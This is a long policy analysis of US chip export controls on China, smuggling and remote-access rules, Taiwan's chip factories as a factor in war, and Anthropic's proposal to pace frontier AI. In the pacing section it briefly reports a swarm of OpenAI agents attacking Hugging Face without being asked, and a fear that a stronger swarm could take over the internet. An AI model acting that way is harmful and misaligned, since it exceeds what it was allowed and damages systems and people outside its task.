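On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes the controls, restricted China's access to advanced chips, the equipment for making them and components for supercomputers, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The rule covered chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia kept selling to China by slowing the connections on two of its chips. By CSIS's count, Chinese companies had acquired about 790,000 of these modified chips before BIS restricted them too in October 2023.

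The 2023 changes also required exporters to get a licence to sell controlled chips anywhere in the world to a company headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*). In December 2024 BIS (2024) added controls on high-bandwidth memory, now the tightest constraint on Huawei's production.

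President Trump's second administration changed its policy on chip sales to China several times. In April 2025 it required a licence to export the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 rule. It reversed that decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales to China. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which can do nearly seven times as much arithmetic per second as the H20.

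The following month, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial for H200 licences with case-by-case review. The rule capped shipments of a chip to China at half of those to American customers and required buyers to keep out unauthorised remote users (Federal Register, 2026). The chips passed through the United States on their way to China so that the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

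### How the November 2026 rule works

By 2026 the largest legal gap in the controls was remote access. A Chinese company needed a licence to buy advanced chips for its own data centre in Malaysia, but it could rent the same chips from a Malaysian owner without one. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reports that BIS reminded exporters of the licence requirement in May. BIS moved to close the rental route with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule it released in mid-November, which took effect on the 19th.

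The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if the sender knows that the centre will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, less than a hundredth of the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger. This is enough for a small start-up to rent what it needs, but too little for a company training a leading model.

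Several provisions make the rule harder to evade:

- Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Ten unconnected sites could each rent out 700 H100s, but a developer would struggle to train a single model across them.
- The rule applies if an owner starts serving Chinese customers after importing the chips.
- It also applies to American chips inside foreign-made servers, however small their share of the server's value.
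- Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one risk losing access to future exports.

Commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that a user sees, are exempt. The exemption could become a loophole because these systems can run on the same chips as other AI models, so an inspector would have to check what software a customer was using.

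The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of smuggling unusually high. Chips for American companies building data centres there are exempt if the exporters report the shipments.

The last main change concerns foundries, which make chips designed by other companies. BIS presumes that an advanced logic chip is for AI data centres, and so needs a licence, unless there is evidence to the contrary. The new rule gives Chinese designers fewer ways to overcome that presumption. Before 2025, Huawei obtained chips from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC through another Chinese company.

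BIS will still judge applications for remote access case by case, so Washington could use the rule to deny access to all Chinese companies or to choose which of them may rent and from whom. The rule also leaves a large gap because, as Nanos and colleagues point out, Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. A bill to regulate remote access passed the House of Representatives in January 2026 but has not become law.

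### Catching up

China's main long-term response has been to make more of its own chips, although Huawei still depends partly on foreign memory. The software for these chips is also improving. In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Tao (2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4-Pro model can run on several Huawei systems using open-source software. Tao also reports that the chipmaker SMIC increased its total capacity by about 10 per cent in a year, but this is weak evidence of progress in AI chips because the total includes many older kinds of chip.

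CSIS predicted in an essay that China would also try to catch up by concentrating its chips, since one laboratory with enough compute could match the American leaders even if the country as a whole was far behind. It judged that China could build clusters of 100,000 chips, as large as the biggest American ones at the time. Horinger now has about that many chips, but they are slower, and Colossus 2 is far larger, so concentrating chips did not close the gap between the largest Chinese and American clusters.

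Buying fewer American chips is part of the same effort, because it leaves more of the market to Huawei. In 2025 Chinese officials questioned the security of the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. Rhodium Group describes Beijing as trying to forgo American chips to drive self-reliance. But Nvidia still sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, which together provide just over a third of the compute that Epoch AI expects from Huawei's production in an average quarter of 2026. The sales suggest that many Chinese companies still want American chips even when their government would prefer them to buy domestic ones. Nvidia then stopped shipping the chips without explaining why.

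### Evading

Trade data, as well as court cases, provide evidence of smuggling. According to Nanos and colleagues, China reports importing 75 times as much in Taiwanese servers as Taiwan reports exporting to China. The figures differ because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it sends them. A server that travels from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China therefore counts as a Taiwanese import in China's figures but as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's.

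That mismatch does not prove smuggling, because the figures include ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. The prices are stronger evidence, since servers that reached China through Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines. Nanos and colleagues estimate the trade's value in 2026 at $11 billion or more. If each server cost $400,000 and held eight AI chips, that would be about 220,000 chips. They think even more chips reach China through the United States.

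Renting compute abroad was mostly legal, as the industry understood the rules. Data centres in Malaysia became a key source of Nvidia compute for China's leading AI companies, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that Parekh summarises. Parekh adds that Washington had largely chosen to allow this. BIS now suggests that some earlier arrangements broke existing rules, but Morrison Foerster considers that interpretation open to challenge.

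The November rule disrupted these routes before BIS had enforced much of it. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, and Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders. Nanos and colleagues also report that data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips and that banks have paused loans. On 23 November the Commerce Department restricted exports to seven companies in the region, including Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying Chinese customers.

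Distillation is another way around a chip shortage, because it saves much of the compute and experimentation that the original model required. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Parekh reports that American laboratories tightened their defences again in November. Blocking distillation is difficult because each question can look like ordinary use, so a company has to find patterns across many accounts. Export controls on chips do not help, since the questions and answers travel over the internet.

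### Retaliating

China has retaliated by restricting exports of minerals. On 3 December 2024, the day after the controls on high-bandwidth memory took effect, it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in electronics and weapons.

China's strongest leverage is over rare earths, because it refines about 90 per cent of the world's supply. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them, in response to American tariffs. Shortages soon forced some Western carmakers to halt production.

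China again used rare earths to respond to US export controls in autumn 2025. At the end of September, BIS issued a rule extending its restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. Less than two weeks later, China announced much broader controls on rare earths, which would have covered many goods made abroad with Chinese material. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met on 30 October, and both sides suspended their new measures for a year. BIS first set its suspension to end on 9 November 2026 (BIS, 2025), but *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (BIS, 2026) prolonged it to 10 January 2027.

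The episode shows that a power behind in compute can still force the leader to hold back if it controls something else the leader needs. China could also lift its restrictions in exchange for concessions, which would not have been possible with a military attack. But the agreement did not end the contest over chips. A week after the extension took effect, BIS issued the rule on remote access. The next day, China's commerce ministry said it firmly opposed the rule and that the rule disrupted global supply chains.

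### Four possible gaps in 2030

The controls could greatly widen the compute gap, but their longer-term effect depends on Chinese factories. Rhodium Group now estimates the gap at about six to one and projects how two American policies would change it.

Under the strict policy, the United States enforces its rules on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. Under the transactional policy, it lets Chinese firms rent compute through the largest American cloud companies. Both policies require closing the illegal routes, because Washington could not otherwise control how much compute China gets or who supplies it.

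| American policy | Chinese chip output | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 | Chinese compute in 2030, if America has 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | grows slowly | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 20 |
| Transactional | grows quickly | 7 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 33 |
| Strict | grows slowly | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 6 |
| Strict | grows quickly | 12 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 20 |

The last column converts the ratios into amounts of compute, assuming that the United States has the same amount in every case. Access to American chips would then add about 14 units to China's compute in 2030, whether its own output had grown slowly or quickly. Fast rather than slow growth in domestic output would add about the same amount.

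The scenarios partly support the claim that controls provide only a short window. Strict enforcement would leave Chinese firms with 42 per cent less compute in 2027 than the transactional policy would. The gap would then fall from 12 to 5 within three years if Chinese output grew quickly, but would keep widening if output grew slowly. How long the window lasts therefore depends on whether China can overcome its shortages of memory and advanced chipmaking equipment, which other American controls are meant to prolong.

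CSIS expects the opposite, that controls will have little effect at first and more later. It says China can combine smuggled, modified and domestic chips into a few competitive clusters for now, but not once a leading model needs millions of chips. The two forecasts differ mostly over enforcement. If smuggling and renting continue, China can stay competitive for longer, while the strict policy would make the shortage serious by next year.

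Another claim is that controls defeat themselves by speeding up Chinese self-reliance. The scenarios cannot test this directly, because Rhodium Group treats China's chip output as a separate uncertainty, but they do allow a worst-case estimate. If strict enforcement were the sole cause of fast growth in Chinese output, the gap in 2030 would be five to one, the same as under a transactional policy with slow growth, and the United States would have had a much wider lead until then. By this measure, even in the worst case, strict enforcement would leave the United States no worse off before 2030. The harm would come afterwards, when China had a large chip industry that Washington could no longer constrain.

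The claim that strict controls give up leverage is stronger. Under the transactional policy with slow Chinese growth, 14 of China's 20 units would come from American chips, and cutting them off would widen the gap from 5:1 to 17:1. If Chinese output had grown quickly, the same cutoff would widen it only from 3:1 to 5:1. Leverage would therefore be greatest if China remained bad at making chips. However, some of the American chips might already be in China, where the United States could not switch them off.

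Using this leverage would also be dangerous. China would lose 14 of its 20 units of compute, or 70 per cent, a share close to the roughly 80 per cent of oil supply that Japan lost in 1941. Keeping China dependent might make relations calmer for years, but it might also make a sudden cut-off much more provocative.

Strict enforcement would create a different problem by doubling the gap in about a year. If China's leaders then expected domestic output to grow slowly, they would have the motive to act early that Powell describes. If they expected it to grow fast, Washington would have that motive instead. Chinese officials know more than American officials about how China's factories are doing, so the two governments could disagree about who was gaining. The transactional policy leads to a smaller American lead but avoids such a sharp change.

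### Denial or dependence

American supporters of denial, including Anthropic and many officials and analysts who favour a hard line on technology exports, think the next few years will matter most. In Rhodium Group's summary, they argue that AI may be months from full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human help, and that the state that gets there first could gain a decisive lead. They conclude that any delay in tightening controls risks letting China get there first. Some supporters also argue that the United States can safely slow its own development only if China has to slow down too.

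BIS's stated reason for the November rule is that rented compute could help hostile states develop weapons, conduct cyberattacks and spread disinformation. This narrower argument doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement, but it doesn't obviously justify restricting every large Chinese AI developer.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is the most prominent advocate of keeping China dependent on American chips. He regards recursive self-improvement as a normal step in AI development and thinks tighter controls would push China towards self-reliance. In April 2026 he called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News. Supporters of this approach argue that if Chinese developers build on American chips, American companies earn money they can spend on research, and Washington can still threaten to cut off the supply.

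Both sides have a commercial interest in the outcome. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, and Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories that may be copying its models. These interests are a reason to check both companies' claims, but they don't show that either company is wrong.

Chinese commentators partly support each side. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms expert whom Tao quotes, expects the gap between the best American and Chinese models to last for some time because large training clusters are expensive. This is what supporters of denial hope for. Another analyst, Ma Jihua, said a long halt in H200 sales could speed up the move to domestic chips, as Huang warned. Chen Jing, of China's Technology and Strategy Research Institute, said Huawei and Cambricon chips can already handle many inference tasks. All three were speaking to a state newspaper that has reason to play down the damage. But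 the news agency AFP similarly reported that the restrictions were limiting access to chips in the short term while strengthening China's incentive to develop its own (Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026)).

A serious weakness in the case for dependence is that China's government does not want to be dependent. It set targets for domestic chip production in 2015, seven years before the first of these controls, and it discouraged purchases of the H20 after Washington allowed them again. American sales might slow the shift to Chinese chips by taking customers from Huawei, but they are unlikely to stop it. The case for denial depends more on timing. If recursive self-improvement gives the leader a decisive advantage in 2027 or 2028, a twelve-to-one lead in those years matters far more than the state of China's chip industry in 2030. If progress is gradual,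 the United States might be giving up revenue and leverage for a temporary lead.

Rhodium Group thinks the most likely result is a muddle, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence at the White House will stop the United States from committing to either policy. At the end of November, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said controls would tighten if the government confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. A muddle could lose the United States part of its lead without gaining it much leverage, since a Chinese government that expects policy to change again has reason to build its own chips even while American ones are available.

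## Taiwan's chip factories as a cause of war or restraint

American companies design most of the world's AI chips, but nearly all of them pass through factories in Taiwan, which China claims as its own. One company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, by the usual industry estimate. Its factories are on Taiwan's western coast, 110 miles from mainland China, according to the policy institute CIRSD. China could therefore stop the growth of American compute without attacking American territory. Analysts disagree about whether the factories make China less likely to go to war over Taiwan, make it more likely to, or make little difference.

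### What has moved abroad

According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, leading AI chips depend on TSMC both to print their logic on silicon wafers and to package that logic with memory. TSMC has little spare capacity for either the United States or China to fall back on. The think tank CNAS (2026) quotes TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, as saying that the company's wafer supply, rather than electricity, limits new data centres.

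By late 2026 TSMC had one factory in full operation in Arizona. It uses a 4-nanometre process, older than the best in Taiwan, and supplies Apple with 100 million chips a year, according to AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026). The factory probably accounts for well under a tenth of TSMC's advanced output. Zhang's *台积电法说会* reports from the company's October earnings call that a second Arizona factory will start making 3-nanometre chips in the third quarter of 2027, and a factory in Japan will do so in 2028.

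TSMC's full plan for Arizona is 12 factories and a research centre, at a cost of $265 billion (Chen, 2026, *TSMC weighs margin hit against long-term AI payoff in US push*). But it is growing faster at home, and over the next few years it will build 13 plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad. President Trump expects the United States to have half of the chip manufacturing business by 2029, whereas the research firm TrendForce projected about 22 per cent of advanced logic by 2030, according to AmCham Taiwan's *Taiwan Leans Into Artificial Intelligence Chips* (2025). TrendForce's figure fits the building schedule much better.

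Packaging lags further behind. Most chips made in Arizona still go back to Taiwan for packaging and testing, and Domino Theory's *The Feedback Loop Driving the Taiwan Crisis* predicts this will continue for several years.

### The silicon shield

In 2000 the journalist Craig Addison coined the term "silicon shield" for the idea that chips protect Taiwan. War would stop the factories, whose chips every large economy needs. China would therefore hurt itself by attacking, and the United States and Japan would have a strong reason to intervene. *How Taiwan Is Turning Tech Supremacy Into a Security Shield* (Campbell, 2026) describes how Taiwan is still betting that its technology, from chips to drones, can deter Beijing.

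A valuable industry might also attract an invader, as oil fields attracted Japan in 1941. In *The Chain of Peace*, Pham and Scholten (2026) argue that an invader of Taiwan would capture factories that soon stopped working, because TSMC depends on foreign suppliers. It needs Japanese chemicals, American design software and lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. If TSMC could run on Taiwanese inputs alone, they argue, China would have good reason to seize it. They find that trade still discourages conflict, but that the effect depends more on whether a state relies on goods it cannot replace than on how much it trades.

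This is a strong argument against seizing the factories but a weaker one against halting their production, since a state that wants to deny chips to its rival does not need the factories to work. In that case, how well the factories protect Taiwan depends on how much China itself would lose.

Bloomberg has forecast that a blockade of Taiwan would cut world output by 5 per cent and a war between the United States and China would cut it by nearly 10 per cent, according to Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026). Bloomberg Economics published a version of this forecast in January 2024 that also gave national figures for the first year. Its economists modelled the effects of losing Taiwanese chips, disrupted shipping, trade barriers and a financial shock.

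| Fall in output, first year | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Blockade | 8.9% | 3.3% |
| War | 16.7% | 6.7% |

China would lose more than twice as large a share of its output as the United States in either case. But much of that loss would come from sanctions and lost trade, which would follow even if Taiwan made no chips. Heavy expected losses also do not always deter a country from going to war, as Japan showed when it attacked the United States in 1941.

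### When America needs Taiwan more than China does

The shield works only if both powers depend on Taiwan, and export controls have made that dependence lopsided. *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, an essay in the technology newsletter Stratechery, argues that China had a strong reason to leave Taiwan alone as long as it needed TSMC. After the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, Chinese companies learned to manage with domestic factories, while American AI came to depend completely on TSMC. A blockade or strike would now set back American AI more than Chinese AI.

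Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* argues that waiting has made sense for China because its military and industrial position relative to the United States has been improving. If the United States were about to gain AI that mattered in war, and China could not, waiting would become the riskier choice. The essay concludes that China's best strategy would then be "taking TSMC off of the board", which it could do with missiles, without an invasion. This is an instance of Powell's commitment problem in which the target is unusually exposed.

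Chinese statements give this fear limited support. In May 2022 Chen Wenling, an economist at a state-linked think tank, said publicly that China should seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions. Chen was not announcing government policy, and seizure makes the least sense of China's options. The day after Trump and Xi met in October 2025, the Chinese embassy in Washington posted that Chinese satellites could observe Hsinchu, where TSMC has its headquarters. Domino Theory interprets the post as a threat to the chip supply, although the embassy addressed it to Taiwanese "separatist forces".

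China has also held seven major military exercises around Taiwan since August 2022, as the United States tightened its chip export controls. The timing alone can't show that chips made China bolder. The first exercise followed a visit to Taipei by the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, and American arms sales and Taiwanese politics are what usually anger China.

China is also less cut off from Taiwanese chips than the argument implies. It still buys them for phones, cars and machinery, and losing them would hurt China's economy even if Huawei supplied every Chinese AI laboratory.

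### Sovereignty and military odds

*The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that AI has changed Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing. China wanted the island long before large language models existed, and Xi has tied his legacy to unification. China fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan in 1995 and 1996, when TSMC was a minor company. Its Anti-Secession Law of 2005 lists the conditions for using force, and all of them concern Taiwan's political status. When Xi warned Trump in May 2026 that mishandling Taiwan could lead to conflict, he called Taiwan the most important issue between the two countries.

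The Council also points to a proposal by Chinese regulators to stop companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from making advanced chips at foreign foundries. A government planning a war to capture TSMC would be unlikely to do that, so the proposal is evidence against a motive to seize Taiwan's factories. But a country that has stopped using those factories also loses less if they are destroyed, which makes the proposal mild evidence for Stratechery's worry about their destruction.

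Taiwan's own leaders now play down the shield. Deputy foreign minister Chen Ming-chi has said that he is "not a true believer in the silicon shield" and that geography and democracy made Taiwan important before semiconductors did.

War games suggest why China has held back so far. In 2023, CSIS published the results of 24 simulations of a Chinese invasion set in 2026. China failed in most of them, although the United States and its allies lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. The outcome depended on whether Taiwan resisted, whether American forces joined in at once and could use bases in Japan, and whether they had enough long-range anti-ship missiles. Chips were not a factor. Such games can show how a war might go, but they offer little evidence about why a government would start one.

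In a CSIS survey of 52 American and 35 Taiwanese specialists, published in early 2024, only about a quarter of the Americans and a sixth of the Taiwanese thought China could invade Taiwan effectively. About nine in ten Americans and six in ten Taiwanese thought it could impose a quarantine, in which its coastguard controls shipping to the island. The specialists were a selected group judging China's ability, not its intent. Sandia National Laboratories' *U.S. Extended Deterrence and China's Gray Zone Tactics Against Taiwan* (2026) likewise finds Taiwan better prepared for an invasion than for a blockade or quarantine.

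China is therefore most able to carry out the options in which chips matter most. Taiwan stores only about 11 days' supply of natural gas, which generates nearly half its electricity, so a blockade could stop the factories within weeks without damaging them. China could then offer to let supply resume. The Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon* describes a scenario in which Beijing uses such pressure to buy 51 per cent of TSMC after its share price collapses. Ownership would still not give China control of the Dutch machines, but threatening to keep the factories idle would give it leverage over everyone who needed them.

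China might act against Taiwan mainly because it claims sovereignty over the island, and it has held back mainly because of the military risk. The chip factories probably affect when and how China would act more than whether it would act at all. That could change if Chinese leaders came to believe that American AI would soon make it permanently impossible for them to take control of Taiwan.

### If supply from Taiwan stopped

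How much would a cut-off narrow the compute gap? The following estimate assumes that supply stops at the end of 2026.

- The United States starts with 30 million H100-equivalents. This is 72 per cent of a world stock that has doubled from 21 million this year. At six to one, China has 5 million.
- Washington immediately cuts off China's rented chips, a little over a quarter of its compute, which leaves about 3.6 million.
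- Chips that have already left TSMC keep arriving for eight weeks, the delay that Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* allows between production and sale. They add 2.3 million to the American stock.
- In the first year, plants outside Taiwan supply 5 per cent of the 15 million that the United States added in 2026. They then expand fivefold in two years, as TSMC's packaging did between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025.
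- China gets no more foreign chips, and nobody destroys installed ones.

The 5 per cent figure is a guess, and it is low because of packaging. A large AI chip uses roughly 15 times as much silicon as a phone processor, so the Arizona capacity that serves Apple could make the logic for a few million AI chips a year, but few plants outside Taiwan could package them.

China's own output is about 1.1 million H100-equivalents this year, counting Huawei and its smaller rivals. The table shows three possible paths for it.

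| Chinese output after the cut-off | Gap at once | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises to 5 million a year by the third year | 8 to 1 | 6 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Stays at 1.1 million a year | 8 to 1 | 7 to 1 | 5.5 to 1 |
| Halves in the first year, then stops | 8 to 1 | 8 to 1 | 9 to 1 |

The gap would hardly close in the first year, because the United States would keep the chips it already had. After three years, the gap would depend mainly on China's factories. Doubling the assumed output from plants outside Taiwan would raise the middle case only from 5.5 to 6.4. The bottom row is quite possible, since Chinese chipmakers also rely on foreign machines, parts and chemicals, and a war would probably end those supplies.

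Stopping Taiwan's chip supply looks more attractive to China when compared with the future it would prevent. In Rhodium Group's scenario of strict American controls and slow Chinese growth, the compute gap between the United States and China reaches 17 to 1 in 2030. A cut-off would narrow the gap most if China's own chip industry were failing.

But China would gain only in relative terms. If American compute kept doubling every year, it would reach 240 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2029, and China would have 14 million even at a ratio of 17 to 1. In the middle row China has 7 million, so it would be giving up half its future compute to hold the United States to about 38 million. That exchange makes sense only for a government that fears American AI more than it values its own. The United States would also still have a stock of 30 million. If recursive self-improvement could run on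 that stock, the attack would have started a war and the danger would remain.

### Moving the factories

American officials say that tying Taiwan's industry to the American economy gives Washington more reason to defend the island. Domino Theory describes an "onshoring paradox", in which factories abroad make a disruption in Taiwan tolerable and so weaken deterrence. Polls show that most Taiwanese worry about this.

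Moving chip production out of Taiwan gives China reasons both to act early and to wait. Cutting off Taiwan's supply would at first remove about 95 per cent of new American AI chips, but this would fall to 75 per cent once plants elsewhere could make and package a quarter of them. China would therefore do better to act early if it wanted to slow American AI, but to wait if it wanted Taiwan itself, because the United States might be less willing to fight for an island it no longer needed. The evidence points more towards sovereignty as China's aim, so moving production probably encourages patience for now and makes the end of the decade more dangerous, unless the United States finds other reasons to stay committed to Taiwan.

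Whether Taiwan's chip factories encourage war or restraint depends largely on which country stops needing them first. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* raises the possibility that China will do so well before the United States. In that interval, China would have little to lose in chips and could do great harm. American dependence would also be at its height, making American intervention more likely. Goldstein (2026) sees that pull toward intervention as a danger to the United States in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*.

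Stratechery proposes restoring the old balance by letting Chinese companies buy the best Nvidia chips and manufacture at TSMC, while banning sales of chipmaking equipment to China. This would give China more to lose, but it would also shrink the American lead, and Beijing may forbid its companies to accept. Building packaging plants outside Taiwan has fewer drawbacks for Washington, and would make the factories already running in Arizona useful in a crisis. TSMC's latest $100 billion investment in Arizona includes packaging, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC announces additional US$100 billion investment in Arizona* (2026). But a new chip factory takes two to three years to build, so the United States will remain exposed through the years when supporters of strict controls expect AI to matter most.

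## The proposal to spend a compute lead on slowing down

Export controls and chip factories help determine how large the American lead becomes, but a lead makes the race safer only if the leader uses it to be careful. In formal models, a leader that is far enough ahead has good reason to do so. The best-known plan for doing this comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up.

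### Three steps and five principles

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down now. Progress had sped up sharply since the summer because AI models were helping to build their successors. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face without being asked. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the whole internet.

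The plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

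Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for its rivals. Under the proposal, the slowdown would be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian regimes, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes and criticises this limit. To protect the lead, Amodei asked Washington to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to act against smuggling, remote access and distillation.

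*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposes a federal law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. The speed limit is the most specific. After finishing a model significantly more capable than earlier ones, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Routine uses of AI in research could continue. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which Amodei thinks no company should attempt.

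Amodei still calls a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, and wants to seek coordination with China while keeping export controls. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had said in June it would support a pause if well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions.

### The lead Anthropic wants

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, explains why the company wants a wide gap. It puts American models "at least several months" ahead of Chinese ones and argues that tighter chip controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. According to the paper, if Chinese laboratories were close behind, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate. It also argues that talks with China on AI safety will go best when the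 United States is far ahead.

This paper is in tension with the pacing essays. In its good scenario, the American lead keeps growing and deters aggression. A slowdown would use up some of that lead, leaving the United States with a smaller military margin.

Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability would allow enough safety research to greatly reduce the risk. That is as long as the target lead in the 2028 paper, and longer than the lead the United States has now. Slowing down for that long would therefore require either a much larger lead or an agreement with China, and the dangerous swarm Amodei describes could arrive before either is in place.

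Anthropic has a commercial interest in much of this proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is winning the race among AI companies, so a rule that slowed everyone equally would help preserve its position. The company has also long lobbied for chip controls, which would handicap its Chinese competitors. Testifying to the Senate for Anthropic in December 2025, Chhabra (2025) called chip access the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the company had reportedly filed to go public days before its June call for a pause. Self-interest explains the requests about China better than it explains Anthropic's decision to delay its own next model, since its rivals carry on working during the delay.

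### How many months the lead is worth

A ratio of compute becomes a length of time if one knows how fast the leader's compute is growing:

lead in months = 12 × ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

If compute grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's has, the 6-to-1 American lead equals about 15 months, and the 12-to-1 lead in openly acquired chips equals about 21.5 months. Smuggling and renting have therefore shortened the American lead by about six months. Imitation may have shortened it by another 6 to 12, which leaves the three-to-nine-month lead seen in models. These conversions are rough. If compute grew only 2.6-fold a year, a 6-to-1 lead would equal 22 months.

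Suppose the United States is six months ahead and China keeps up its present pace. A complete stop would use up the lead in six months, and working at half speed would use it up in twelve. Either way, American companies would reach any given level of capability six months later than they otherwise would.

The lead would last longer if China had to catch up without distillation. If quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research, as Gan assumed, a country with a sixth of the leader's compute works at about 40 per cent of the leader's pace. It would need nearly 15 months to match six months of American progress. Distillation therefore weakens the plan both by shortening the lead and by helping China close the remaining gap faster.

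Theft of the model weights could end the lead in model quality overnight, and a government that had planned to use all six months for safety would lose that time. This is a good reason to spend the first part of any delay on protecting the weights, something Anthropic says it is doing.

Imitation favours slowing down in one respect. *America First*, an essay from the summer of 2026, suggests that if Chinese releases depend on American ones, slower American releases would slow China too. The essay admits that this is speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign release derives from American models. If the share is large, an America that spent its whole lead on slowing down would be more likely to end up level with China than far behind it, because China cannot copy models that have not been built.

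### Do safety rules cost only 1 or 2 per cent?

In a November 2025 post on Astral Codex Ten, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander argued that safety rules would cost too little to affect the race. He put the annual budgets of two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities at $5 million and $15 million. A large company might spend $25 million on similar work, a thousandth of the cost of a $25 billion training run. People at AI laboratories told Alexander that delay and complexity would raise the true cost to about 1 per cent of the cost of training. Later rules, such as outside audits and checks on where chips are, might add another 1 per cent. A tenfold American advantage in compute would then shrink to about 9.8 times.

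The table converts this and other costs into time, again assuming fourfold growth.

| Cost or choice | Effect on the American lead |
|---|---|
| Safety rules that add 2 per cent to training costs | 5 days |
| A 60-to-90-day wait after one new model | at most 30 to 45 days |
| A six-week delay to all progress | 6 weeks |
| Rhodium's transactional chip policy instead of its strict one, in 2027 | nearly 5 months |
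| Safety rules that double training costs | 6 months |

Alexander's main comparison still holds, since chip policy could change the lead by almost thirty times as much as the rules he had in mind. Some of his other assumptions look weaker now. The compute ratio is nearer six than ten, though this does not change the five-day figure, because a 2 per cent cost shortens any lead by the same amount of time. More seriously, he expected the lead in models to follow the lead in compute, which he put at one to two years. The actual lead in models is three to nine months, which leaves much less time for slowing down.

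The proposed rules have also become more demanding. Alexander estimated the effect of disclosure and testing, whereas Amodei now proposes waiting. The nonprofit METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). A laboratory that lost all of that help would still work at about half speed, so a 90-day wait would delay it by at most 45 days. The actual delay should be shorter because the laboratory could keep using older models. The United States could go through at least four such waits before a six-month lead was gone. But if AI came to do nearly all the research, each 90-day wait could cause a delay of almost 90 days.

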